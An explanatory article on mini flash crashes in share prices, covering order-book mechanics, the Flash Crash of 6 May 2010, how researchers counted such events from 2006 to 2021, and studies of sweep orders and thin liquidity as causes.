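# Mini flash crashes as warnings of larger algorithmic market failures

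## How a share price can collapse in a second, and what happened on 6 May 2010

A mini flash crash is a jump or fall in the price of a single share that is over within about a second and a half. Nanex, an American market-data company, publicized these events in late 2010, after searching trading records for the cause of the Flash Crash, the market-wide fall and recovery of 6 May 2010. It found thousands of them, from the years before that day and from after it. News about the companies does not explain them, and the price usually went straight back to about where it had been. Researchers, traders and regulators have disagreed ever since about whether the small crashes were an early sign of the large one. Judging this requires understanding how a price can move so far so quickly, which depends on how an exchange matches buyers with sellers.

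### The order book

The share price on a news ticker is only the price of the latest trade, and a share has no official price during the trading day. The exchange's computer keeps a list of standing offers, called the order book. Each offer to buy, or bid, gives a quantity and the highest price the buyer will pay, and each offer to sell gives the lowest price the seller will take. Traders call these offers limit orders, and each one stays in the book until somebody trades against it or its owner cancels it. A market order has no price attached and trades at once against the offers in the book, starting with the best price and moving to progressively worse ones.

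Liquidity is how much people can trade at once without moving the price much. In practice, this means the number of shares in the order book close to the best price. Market makers, firms that post bids and offers all day and earn the spread between them, supply much of it. Many of the fastest market makers are high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in milliseconds or less and hold positions briefly. They can cancel quotes as fast as they post them. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, cite measurements in which traders on Nasdaq responded to a changed quote within two to three milliseconds. The shares shown on a screen may therefore be gone before an order reaches them.

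In this invented example, a share last traded at $50.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $50.02. Somebody sends one exchange a market order to sell 2,200 shares. The table shows the bids in that exchange's book and how the order affects them.

| Bid price | Shares wanted at that price | Shares sold there | Total sold so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| $49.95 | 300 | 300 | 700 |
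| $49.90 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
| $49.80 | 200 | 200 | 1,200 |
| $49.70 | 200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| $49.60 | 200 | 200 | 1,600 |
| $49.50 | 100 | 100 | 1,700 |
| $49.40 | 100 | 100 | 1,800 |
| $49.30 | 100 | 100 | 1,900 |
| $49.15 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| $49.00 | 600 | 200 | 2,200 |

The exchange's computer executes these trades in a few milliseconds, and the last one is 2% below the starting price. The seller has received $109,310, which is $690 less than 2,200 shares would have brought at $50.00. If the company has 100 million shares, its market value at the last traded price has dropped by $100 million, although nobody has changed their mind about the company. The best bid is now $49.00 and the lowest offer is still $50.02, so anyone who thinks the share is worth about $50 has a reason to post a new bid just under $50, and the next trade may well take place at $49.98.

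If the seller had used a limit order at $49.90, the selling would have stopped after 1,000 shares. An order of only 1,100 shares would have caused the same fall if the market makers had cancelled half of every bid a moment earlier. A fall like this therefore depends on the depth of the order book as much as on the size of the order.

Golub and colleagues give a real example from 7 October 2008, when Goldman Sachs's share price on the New York Stock Exchange fell $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately recovered. The crash involved 58 trades and 86,000 shares. All but the first trade were marked as intermarket sweep orders, which can trade through one exchange's book immediately if the sender also sends orders to match the best quotes elsewhere.

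### What counts as a mini flash crash

Nanex defines a mini flash crash as a price move of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in which the price ticks down at least ten times before it ticks up. The same conditions in reverse define an upward event, so spikes also count as crashes. IBM had one on 25 January 2011, when its share price rose 2.2% in less than a second and then dropped back. The invented order above would also meet the definition, with exactly ten downward ticks.

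The definition covers only the pattern of prices, not what caused the move, whether there was news, how many shares were traded, or whether the price recovered. *Mini Flash Crashes* (Laly and Petitjean, 2019) includes the recovery and the absence of news in its verbal definition, but the three numerical conditions it takes from Nanex include neither. Where prices move in whole cents, the percentage condition also has no effect on shares under $12.50, because ten ticks lower the price by at least ten cents, which is already more than 0.8%.

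Nanex's 1.5-second limit excludes slower moves. Laly and Petitjean mention a security with the ticker AMJ that fell about 6.5%, from $34.90 to $32.61, on 11 October 2011 and recovered, all in just under four seconds. By their reading it fails the limit, though Nanex had presented it as a prime example. Laly and Petitjean therefore widened their own window to 2.5 seconds. Other researchers use ten seconds, or call the events "ultrafast extreme events" or "flash equity failures", so counts from different papers are not always comparable.

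### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Share prices in the United States were already falling that day on worries about European government debt. In their first account, CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs of the two American market regulators called it a "significant, but not extraordinary" down day up to the early afternoon. (The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC, oversees futures; the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, oversees shares.)

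The sharp fall started in Chicago, in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which later reports named as Waddell & Reed, started an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. According to the official description, reproduced in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the program fed in sell orders at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

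High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought the first contracts, then began selling them to one another in what the regulators' staff called a "hot-potato" effect. This mattered because a program following the 9% rule, which sells a fixed fraction of volume, sells faster when volume rises, even if much of that volume is the same contracts changing hands again. Arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold the equivalent shares and index funds, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges. According to the passages of the official report that Mother Jones (2010) reprinted, investors selling for reasons of their own sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while investors buying for reasons of their own bought only about 50,000.

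At 2:45:28 bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini book, less than 1% of the morning's level. The fund's program alone had been selling about 2,600 contracts a minute on average, a rate that would have used up those bids in about 25 seconds. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, then halted the contract for five seconds. The safeguard acts when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell at market once the price falls to a given level. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes and gained 6.4% in the next 23. In a reply reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange credited the pause for the recovery, saying that five seconds gave traders time to enter new orders. The exchange had an obvious interest in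 that explanation, but the timing fits it.

Many individual shares had their worst minutes after futures prices had started to recover. Firms that normally supplied liquidity had programs that paused automatically when prices moved abnormally. According to SIFMA (2020), the trade association of American securities firms, some then widened their spreads, some cut the size of their offers and some withdrew entirely. Stop-loss orders from ordinary investors arrived as market orders in nearly empty books. At the lowest prices, they traded against stub quotes, which The TRADE, a trading-industry magazine, describes as offers so far from the market that they are not meant to trade. A bid of one cent, for example, lets a market maker meet a formal duty to quote without really taking part in the market. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51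 by 2:50.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled those trades after the close, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The same article reports that more than 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price. Exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of securities that trade like a single share, made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. At the low point the market had lost $862 billion in value, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* (2010). By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

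### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC published their final account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September 2010. They identified the 75,000-contract sale as the trigger, in a market that was already nervous and thin. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by taking the last contracts at the best bid and selling off their own holdings as liquidity ran out. Their study was not fully independent of the official account, because all four had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors and the regulators' narrative drew partly on an early version of their paper.

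Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) made a more independent check in *The Flash Crash*, using order messages for the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund at millisecond detail. They found the official explanation consistent with the data and built a simulation in which large sell orders of that kind, in those conditions, could produce such a crash. The evidence can't show much more than that because, as they stress, nobody can rerun the day or inspect the programs that were trading.

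Nanex disagreed, and published its own analysis four days before the regulators did. It blamed a flood of quotes that overloaded and delayed the New York Stock Exchange's data feed. On its reading of the fund's trades, summarised by Golub and colleagues, the program waited for buyers to come to it and so did not use up liquidity, and it did most of its selling after the market had hit bottom. The second claim is fairly consistent with the official figures, which show that the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The main dispute is how much those 35,000 mattered. The regulators' staff had already noted in their preliminary findings that the same trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. Size alone therefore cannot explain the crash, and the official account also depends on the thin market and the 9% rule, which ignored price.

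James Angel, a finance professor, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in December 2010 that trading firms had responded rationally to delays in market data by stopping until they knew what was wrong. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (Varma, 2010) criticizes the regulators for dismissing the delays because professional firms buy faster private feeds, without asking what small investors were seeing. Aldrich and colleagues found a lag in reported trades in the S&P 500 fund that began at about the same time as the crash and grew. Prices recovered immediately after the late trades began to be labelled as late. They call the finding preliminary, and could not tell whether the lag drove traders away or merely resulted from the rush of trading.

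In 2015 American authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing. They said he had placed large sell orders, which he meant to cancel, to make the market look full of sellers. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. The orders were deep in the order book, far from the current price, and imbalances between buy and sell orders at that depth had almost no relation to where prices went next.

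### Three readings of the small crashes

The small crashes may have been statistical precursors of 6 May, meaning that they shared a causal path with the larger crash and made it more likely or easier to foresee. If so, they should have been more frequent before a large crash than at other times. Checking this takes a base rate, which is how often small crashes happen whether or not a large one follows, and a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable they are before a large crash than at other times. Suppose, for illustration, that a burst of small crashes occurs in 30% of the weeks before a market-wide collapse and in 10% of all other weeks. The likelihood ratio is three, so a burst gives some warning. If bursts occurred in 10% of both, the ratio would be one and a burst would give no warning. The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues came close to the precursor view when they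 described the small events as "fractures" with a hidden link to the slow breaking of the financial system after 2006.

According to Wall Street On Parade's *Flash Crash Report Raises Flags on Quasi Stock Exchanges Inside Wall Street*, Nanex searched backwards from 6 May and found a close match on 28 April. Quote traffic reached saturation, then trades in the E-mini and the big index funds surged, a New York quote was delayed, and prices dropped suddenly, though by less than on 6 May. Because Nanex was looking for a match, this single case is only weak evidence that the pattern warns of a larger crash. Testing that would require counting how often the pattern appeared without a larger crash following.

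Another possibility is that the small crashes were the same mechanism at a smaller scale. Golub and colleagues call them "scaled down versions" of 6 May, and as in the invented order book, selling meets too few bids and the price drops until it finds one. If so, mini flash crashes could show how a large crash works and where to put safeguards, but a rise in their number would not necessarily indicate when a large one is due. There is a serious difference, though. Golub and colleagues found that the small crashes take place on a single exchange, often while good bids remain untouched on others, whereas on 6 May bids vanished from futures, funds and shares together. As Laly and Petitjean point out, a fall that lasts minutes also gives people time to decide to pull out, unlike one that lasts half a second.

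The remaining possibility is that the small crashes were errors with separate local causes, such as a mistyped quantity, a faulty program or a quirk in the rules for routing orders. Golub and colleagues put most of the blame on those rules, which is a little hard to reconcile with their phrase "scaled down versions". If the errors were unrelated, the small crashes should follow the amount of trading rather than the condition of the market, and fixing the local faults would remove them without making another crash like that of 6 May any less likely.

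Different crashes may well fit different readings. One early piece of evidence comes from the E-mini. The safeguard that halted its trading on 6 May had also been triggered several times in the autumn of 2008, in conditions that the regulators' staff judged similar. Yet the same staff called the fall and rebound of 6 May unprecedented in speed and scope. Emptied order books therefore seem to be much more common than market-wide crashes. This would be expected if large and small crashes share a mechanism, but it is also a reason to doubt that any single halt of this kind was much help in predicting what would follow.

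## Counting small crashes in trading records, 2006 to 2021

Whether the small crashes gave any warning of the crash of 6 May 2010 depends partly on how many there had been and when they happened. American exchanges report each trade, and each change in their best quotes, to a shared public feed. After 6 May, Nanex, a company that relays such market data to subscribers, searched the record back to the start of 2006 for small crashes.

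### How the search worked and when the results appeared

Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the Nanex search in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*. A program reads one share's trades in time order, ignoring any trade at the same price as the one before. Each lower price adds one to a count of downward ticks, and a higher price ends the run. The program keeps the run if it meets Nanex's conditions on the number of ticks, the time taken and the size of the price fall. It looks for spikes in the same way.

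The ten-tick condition helps filter out bad data. If a $50.00 trade is misreported at $5.00, the record shows one enormous tick down and another up, and the search ignores both. But the condition also excludes some real failures. When a market order reaches an almost empty order book, the price may fall by half in two or three ticks. That is worse than most of the crashes on the list, but it has too few ticks to be counted.

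Small crashes are hard to count because there is so much data. Golub and colleagues had to process billions of trades and quotes to study only four months. In *A Taxonomy of Mini Flash Crashes*, Nokerman (2015) attributes the shortage of research to the need for very powerful computers and large quantities of data.

Nokerman dates Nanex's publication of its findings to November 2010, the month in which the New York Times reported on about a dozen of the events. No published count existed before then, so regulators and exchanges had no series of numbers to watch in 2009 or in the spring of 2010. Traders may have noticed individual crashes, and anyone with the data and the computers could have run the same search earlier, but apparently nobody did. Nanex chose its thresholds after 6 May, so the 0.8% and the 1.5 seconds are conventions that one company adopted with a particular crash in mind.

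### 18,520 events in five years

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, counted 18,520 events in American shares between 3 January 2006 and 3 February 2011. They used the Nanex rule, and one of them, Eric Hunsader, worked at Nanex. They describe the total only as more than one event per trading day, but the period has 1,282 trading days, so the average is a little over 14 a day.

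Crashes and spikes accumulated at almost the same rate throughout. Shorter events were more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds. The ten shares with the most events were all in financial institutions.

The average of 14 hides large changes from year to year. *Millisecond mayhem* (2011), a post on the blog Physics of Finance, quotes totals that Nanex had given to the press: 2,715 events in 2009, 1,818 in 2010, and 139 from the start of 2011 to 3 February. The press report described the events as moves of about 1% or more in less than a second, followed by a recovery, which is stricter than the Nanex definition. But the totals end on the same day as the data of Johnson and colleagues, so they probably come from the same catalogue, and the journalist probably simplified the definition. If so, subtracting them from the catalogue's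 18,520 events leaves 13,848 for 2006 to 2008, which means three quarters of the small crashes in the catalogue happened more than sixteen months before the large crash of May 2010.

### Autumn 2008 and May 2010

Golub and colleagues give monthly totals for September to November 2008 and for May 2010. They say their 5,140 events are 27.75% of all those reported for 2006 to 2011, so they evidently used the same total of 18,520. The daily rates in the table are each month's total divided by its number of trading days.

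| Month | Events | Spikes | Crashes | Events per trading day | Average size | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 1,058 | 527 | 531 | 50 | 2.69% | 437 ms |
| October 2008 | 2,919 | 1,709 | 1,210 | 127 | 2.14% | 432 ms |
| November 2008 | 672 | 337 | 335 | 35 | 2.17% | 374 ms |
| May 2010 | 491 | 187 | 304 | 25 | 4.12% | 319 ms |

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and October was the worst month of the panic that followed. It had five times as many small crashes per day as May 2010, the month of the Flash Crash. Most of the October events were upward spikes, even though share prices in general were falling steeply. In May 2010, crashes outnumbered spikes and the average event was about twice as large as in October 2008, probably because so many order books were empty on the afternoon of 6 May.

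These months are a poor sample for testing whether small crashes and market turmoil go together. Golub and colleagues picked them because they were highly volatile and had the most crashes, so the two were bound to coincide in their data. A test needs the quiet months, and above all the period from January 2009 to April 2010, which led up to the Flash Crash. The figures for that period are coarser, but combining the yearly totals with the monthly ones gives a rough picture. The table assumes that all these totals come from one catalogue.

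| Period | Events | Trading days | Events per trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 to August 2008, and December 2008 | 9,199 | 692 | 13 |
| September to November 2008 | 4,649 | 63 | 74 |
| 2009 | 2,715 | 252 | 11 |
| 2010 without May | 1,327 | 232 | 6 |
| May 2010 | 491 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 January to 3 February 2011 | 139 | 23 | 6 |

On these figures, small crashes were becoming less common before the large one. The rate in 2009 was slightly lower than in the ordinary months of 2006 to 2008, and the rate in 2010 outside May was about half that of 2009. The yearly total for 2010 doesn't show how many events came before May and how many after, so a rise in March or April is possible. But even if all 1,327 events had happened between January and April, and none from June to December, the rate would have averaged 16 a day, which is not far above the rate for 2006 to 2008 and less than a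 quarter of the rate in autumn 2008.

The rate of 25 a day in May 2010 also adds little to the case for a warning. Only three of that month's twenty trading days came before 6 May, so nearly all of the total comes from that day and the unsettled weeks after it. Had Nanex's numbers existed in April 2010, someone watching them would most likely have concluded that the problem was going away.

### Counts by other researchers

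All of these totals depend on one company's catalogue, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Other researchers have run similar searches on trading records from other suppliers.

A team led by Braun, whose work Laly and Petitjean summarise, found 5,529 events among S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008, or about 11 per trading day from large companies alone. The team's records gave times only to the nearest second.

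Desagre and colleagues searched 120 shares, split equally between large, medium and small companies, for 2008, 2009 and one week of February 2010. They found 510 events, an average of one a day. The burst came after the Lehman bankruptcy, with 316 events in the following month, 44 of them in the first week and about 90 in each of the remaining weeks. Their draft is marked as preliminary and has some arithmetical slips, such as giving the 316 events as 65% of the total when they are 62%. The pattern is still clear enough, and it matches Nanex's for the same autumn.

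Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, extended the record by a decade by applying the Nanex rule to 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 2021. They found 526 events in 2014, about two a day, and 1,461 in 2021, about six a day. Of the 2021 events, 492 occurred on 28 January, 444 of them in American Airlines shares. They attribute the surge to that month's short squeeze, in which rising prices forced investors who had bet on a fall to buy shares, pushing prices up further.

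Small crashes also happen outside the United States. Desagre and colleagues cite counts for Spain and Italy from Félez-Viñas (2018). Between November 2012 and April 2013, one country's main share index had 2,105 events, about 17 a day, and the other's had 947, about 8 a day. Desagre and colleagues give Spain the larger total but Italy the larger daily rate, so either the totals or the daily rates must be the wrong way round. Both counts are very high for indices with only 35 shares (Spain) and 40 shares (Italy).

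### Why the totals are not comparable

The 2006–2011 total of 14 small crashes a day covers the whole American market, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the totals of two a day in 2014 and six a day in 2021, which cover only 100 shares. The next table gives a fairer measure, the number of events per share per year. These figures are approximate because the Braun team used only S&P 500 shares that traded continuously through both years.

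| Count | Shares | Period | Events | Events per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun team | S&P 500 | 2007–2008 | 5,529 | about 6 |
| Desagre and colleagues, large companies | 40 | 2008–2009 | 423 | 5 |
| Desagre and colleagues, medium companies | 40 | 2008–2009 | 76 | 1 |
| Desagre and colleagues, small companies | 40 | 2008–2009 | 11 | 0.1 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 | 2014 | 526 | 5 |
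| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 | 2021 | 1,461 | 15 |
| Félez-Viñas, higher total | 35 or 40 | Nov. 2012–Apr. 2013 | 2,105 | 105 to 120 |
| Félez-Viñas, lower total | 35 or 40 | Nov. 2012–Apr. 2013 | 947 | 47 to 54 |

Large American companies had about five or six events per share per year in 2007–2008, 2008–2009 and 2014, so these rates agree more closely than the raw totals do. Small companies had almost none, even though their order books are thinner, because their shares trade much less often and a run of ten price changes within 1.5 seconds requires a lot of trading. A total therefore depends heavily on which companies the researcher includes.

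Even these adjusted rates are only roughly comparable, because researchers also set different thresholds, treat doubtful trades differently and search different hours.

#### Thresholds

The time limit matters least. When Henrichs and colleagues raised it from 1.5 to two seconds, the total rose from 526 to 585 in 2014 and from 1,461 to 1,564 in 2021. These small increases fit Johnson and colleagues' finding that most events are over in a fraction of a second. The two-second limit Félez-Viñas used can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the European markets and the American one. Emptier order books or a different price threshold are more likely explanations.

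A fixed size threshold will pick up more events in a volatile market, even if nothing about the trading system has changed. In October 2008 share prices were swinging so widely that a move of 0.8% was much less remarkable than in a calm month, so some of the October peak must come from volatility.

One remedy is to define an extreme move relative to other moves in the same share. Desagre and colleagues tried this by cutting the trading day into 1.5-second intervals and taking the largest 0.1% of price changes for each share. They got 29,424 events from the same 74 shares in which the Nanex rule had found 510. The median move was also much smaller, at 0.40% compared with 1.12% under the Nanex rule. But the total doesn't measure how fragile the market was, because a rule that selects one interval in a thousand from a sample of 29,390,400 will always return about 29,390, whether the market is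 calm or in a panic. Such counts can show when within a period the largest moves came, and they help in studying who was trading at the time, but they can't serve as a base rate.

Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, found a better compromise. According to Desagre and colleagues, the regulator's researchers compared each move with the share's average volatility over the previous 20 trading days, and required a move of at least 1%, unusually heavy trading and a reversal of at least half the move within 30 minutes. They found only 40 events in British trading from January 2014 to June 2015. Desagre and colleagues reject this method because it admits moves that last up to ten minutes, which they would call flash crashes rather than mini flash crashes. Still, the British rule requires a recovery, which the Nanex conditions do not, and its 40 events may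 be closer to what most people would regard as a malfunction.

#### Doubtful trades

The catalogue probably contains some errors despite the ten-tick condition. When Golub and colleagues calculated the average event size, they left out shares that trade for pennies and any event with a price change of more than 100%, because these distorted the average. The monthly totals still include them. A share price that more than doubles in 1.5 seconds may reflect a real trade against an absurd quote or a fault in the data, and the price record alone does not show which.

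Exchanges often cancel the most extreme trades, which further complicates the count. Physics of Finance gives the example of RLJ Lodging Trust, which began trading on 11 May 2011 at $17.25. Shortly afterwards, a number of its shares traded at $0.0001, all in less than a second, and those trades were later voided. Removing cancelled trades from the data excludes the cases that worried people most, but keeping them means counting prices that nobody ended up paying. The RLJ episode might not qualify under the Nanex rule anyway, because many trades at the same price add only one tick.

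#### Trading hours

The normal U.S. trading day runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., but people can also trade electronically before and after it, when the order book has few offers. On 2 May 2011, after the close, Abbott Laboratories jumped from $50 to more than $250 in less than a second, and Pfizer rose from $27.60 to $88.71. The exchanges cancelled those trades too.

Desagre and colleagues searched only normal trading hours, whereas Henrichs and colleagues included early and late trading and found most of their events just after 9:30 a.m. and just after 4:00 p.m. Their totals for 2014 and 2021 are therefore higher than a search of normal hours would have produced, which weakens the table's evidence that the rate of small crashes was stable. If large companies had about five events per share in 2014 with the additional hours included, they had fewer in normal hours, and small crashes had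 become rarer since 2008.

### Clusters

Small crashes cluster in time and in particular shares. Desagre and colleagues found 27% of their events in the first and last five minutes of the normal trading day, which together make up less than 3% of it. More than half came in the first and last half hours, when traders are setting up or closing out their positions and prices move a lot.

Mini flash crashes also cluster by industry. According to Laly and Petitjean, the Braun team found an average of 33 events per financial company over 2007 and 2008, about three times the S&P 500 average. In an earlier study, Golub and Keane found that 31% of events were in finance, insurance and real estate and 30% were in manufacturing. The concentration in banks is understandable, since traders were least certain about bank shares during the banking crisis.

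The most important pattern for anyone looking for a warning is that mini flash crashes cluster by day. Henrichs and colleagues found that in both 2014 and 2021, days with several events were often followed by similar days. They suggest that offers that disappear from an order book take time to return, and that further sudden moves are more likely in the meantime. The busiest day of 2014 had 33 events, about 6% of that year's total. The busiest day of 2021 had a third of that year's total, and excluding it lowers the year's rate from about six events a day to about four.

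Because the events cluster, their number greatly overstates the amount of evidence. The 444 events in American Airlines on one day in January 2021 are one episode with one cause, and entering them in a statistical test as 444 separate observations would make the result look far more certain than it is. It would be more sensible to count bursts, or days with an unusually high number of events. On that basis, the five years of the Nanex catalogue provide very little evidence. A quarter of its events fall in the autumn 2008 burst, which came during a financial crisis that everyone could already see. No market collapse followed the January 2021 burst, and Henrichs and colleagues describe 2021 as a year in which the stock market recovered from the pandemic.

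## What caused the small crashes: studies of orders and traders

Small crashes were becoming rarer in the sixteen months before 6 May 2010, so their number would have given little warning. They could still have revealed something about the large crash if both came about in the same way. Trading records do not include traders' reasons, but they show which kinds of order moved the price and how full the order book was. A few datasets also show what kind of firm was on each side of a trade.

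### The rule that protected only the best price

An American share trades on many exchanges at once, and each exchange keeps its own order book. The SEC wrote the Order Protection Rule (Rule 611) because a customer could otherwise sell on one exchange for less than a buyer on another was willing to pay. In the years these studies cover, the rule forbade an exchange to execute a trade at a worse price than the best quote displayed elsewhere. But it protected only the best bid and the best offer on each exchange, and not the lower bids, which often make up most of the book.

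According to Laly and Petitjean, the SEC made an exception for institutions that wanted to trade a large quantity quickly on one exchange. They could send an intermarket sweep order, which the exchange executes at once, down to the sender's limit price, without checking prices elsewhere. The sender must simultaneously send orders to take the best quotes on all the other exchanges.

The invented order book in which 2,200 shares pushed a price from $50.00 to $49.00 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that book is on exchange A, and exchange B has bids for 200 shares at $50.00 and 2,000 at $49.98. A trader who wants to sell 2,400 shares sends a sweep order for 2,200 to exchange A, with a limit of $49.00, and another for 200 to exchange B. The second order takes B's best bid, so the trader has complied with the rule. The price on A falls by 2%, while the buyers at $49.98 on B get no shares.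 Selling 1,800 of the shares to those buyers instead would have brought in $654 more. A trader in a hurry may accept that loss, because the bids at $49.98 could disappear before another order reaches them.

Ordinary orders can have the same effect. Golub and colleagues credit Dennis Dick of Bright Trading with first explaining how. An exchange that receives an order while another exchange has a better price must route part of the order there. Once the order has used up the best quotes elsewhere, the first exchange can fill the rest from its own order book, even if that book holds few orders. Laly and Petitjean add that the exchange must first wait for the others to update their quotes, which would make such a crash harder to produce.

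### How many crashes sweep orders started

The fall in Goldman Sachs's share price on 7 October 2008 closely fits the sweep pattern, since all but the first of its 58 trades were sweeps. About $10 million of shares changed hands at around $118 each, and the trades moved down the order book by an average of about three cents each. The record does not identify the sender, who must have set a limit price low enough to allow the whole 1.6% fall.

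Golub and colleagues sorted all 5,140 events in their four months of data this way. They attributed a crash to sweep orders if every trade in it carried the sweep mark, except any opening trades priced within the previous second's best quotes. The exception covers trades like the first Goldman Sachs trade, which could be part of complying with the rule. They attributed a crash to automatic routing if its trades were ordinary and earlier trades had just used up the best quotes on every exchange that had them.

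Sweep orders started 3,488 of the events (67.85%), and automatic routing started 238 (4.64%). The other 1,414 (27.51%) fit neither description. Sweep orders started between 66% and 77% of the events in each of the four months.

Those figures matter because most trades were not sweeps in general. Sweep orders made up 87% of the trades in the small crashes. Golub and colleagues cite a study by Wood, Upson and McInish which found that sweep orders made up 32% of the volume during the crash of 6 May 2010. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts trades and the second counts shares, but the gap is wide.

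The conclusion that the rule caused the crashes faces stronger objections. The sweep mark shows how an order reached the exchange, but not why the sender chose an exchange with so few bids, or why there were so few. All four months were highly volatile, so the split may differ in calm months. Golub and colleagues also assign each crash to a single exchange, whereas Desagre and colleagues, who pooled trades from all exchanges, say that most of the events come from successive trades on different exchanges. If they are right, a sweep through one order book can't fully explain the crashes, even in the United States.

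The rule is also American, but small crashes happen in Britain, Spain, Italy and Austria too. (Mestel, Steffen and Theissen studied the Austrian crashes and their relation to algorithmic trading in 2024.) Laly and Petitjean report that Félez-Viñas found fewer small crashes and faster recoveries in Spain and Italy where trading was spread over several venues, though small companies benefited least. Golub and colleagues, by contrast, blame the splitting of trade among exchanges as well as the rule. The rule and the sweep order may therefore explain the form of many American crashes without being necessary for small crashes in general.

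Johnson and colleagues, who compiled the catalogue of 18,520 events, also doubted that any rule was responsible. They argued that a rule designed to control price moves in one direction could not be the cause, because crashes and spikes were about equally common. That is a good argument against blaming limits on short selling, for example, which apply only when prices fall. It does not count against Golub and colleagues' explanation, because the Order Protection Rule works the same way for buyers and sellers.

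### One large order or many small ones

Johnson and colleagues thought the more likely cause was trading programs reacting to one another too quickly for any person to intervene. If so, a small crash should consist of many small orders in rapid succession. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues tested this in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018), using their 5,529 events in S&P 500 shares from 2007 and 2008.

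For each crash they found the largest single drop in the best bid, and for each spike the largest single rise in the best offer. They reasoned that a big jump in one step must come from one large market order going through several price levels, while a series of small steps within a fraction of a second would point to many small orders, which only programs can send so quickly. A single step moved the quote by at least 0.5% in 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes, a single step moved it by at least 0.8%, enough to meet the size condition for a mini flash crash on its own.

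Braun and colleagues say in their abstract that a single market order made the largest part of the move in at least 60% of events. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because a step of 0.5% is only about a third of the average move, which was about 1.4% for crashes and 1.5% for spikes. The firmer result is that in more than 40% of cases, one step was big enough by itself to count as a crash or spike.

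It is also unclear whether the step always came from an order, because the best bid drops just as abruptly, without any sale, if the buyers at the best prices cancel their bids. Braun and colleagues call an order large if it moves the quote a long way, so an order for only a few hundred shares counts as large if the book is nearly empty. Their result is therefore compatible with thin order books as the main cause.

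Another difficulty is that their records gave times only to the second, so they could not measure how long each event lasted. An exchange executes a single order within a few milliseconds, but the average event in Golub and colleagues' data lasted 413 milliseconds, which suggests that several orders were usually involved. Desagre and colleagues, with millisecond records, found a median duration of 60 milliseconds, and some events lasted less than one. A single order explains the very short crashes well, but in the longer ones programs may have been reacting to one another.

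In the 2017 draft of *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017), most of the events were "not primarily due to High Frequency Trading". The published version has the more cautious wording "not necessarily due to feedbacks in High Frequency Trading", which is closer to what the data can support. The test shows that a person could have caused many of these crashes with one badly judged order, but it doesn't show that people did, because a program can also send one large order.

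### How full the book was

Braun and colleagues compared the order books of Goldman Sachs, which had 124 events in 2008, and Apple, which had nine. Goldman Sachs's book had many empty price levels, whereas Apple's had offers at nearly every price, so the same order would have moved Goldman Sachs's share price much further.

Henrichs and colleagues, from the same research group, repeated the analysis for 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 2021, using much finer time records. Depending on the year and the direction, between 40% and 62% of events still had a single step of more than 0.5% in the best quote. They then compared the size of the step with the number of shares traded by the time the price had moved 0.8%. The biggest steps tended to come when few shares had traded, the opposite of what they would expect if unusually big orders were the cause. They concluded that a shortage of liquidity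 mattered more than order size.

They also looked at the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, over its last 400 changes before each event. On average, it began to widen before the price moved. They think traders cancel offers, which leaves gaps in the book, and a market order then moves the price across a gap. If so, it makes little difference whether the order came from a person or a program, because either can cancel an offer or send a market order.

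This widening of spreads is the closest thing in the literature to a warning sign for an individual small crash, but there are reasons to be careful with it. Many of the events happened just after 4:00 p.m., when normal trading ends and spreads widen anyway, so some of the average widening may only reflect the time of day. Spreads also varied greatly between events. A second measure, which divides price changes by the volume traded, behaved differently around the events. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that this measure does not work at such short time scales, which is plausible but means that only one of their two measures supports their conclusion. They also lacked the full order book and had to infer its condition from the best quotes.

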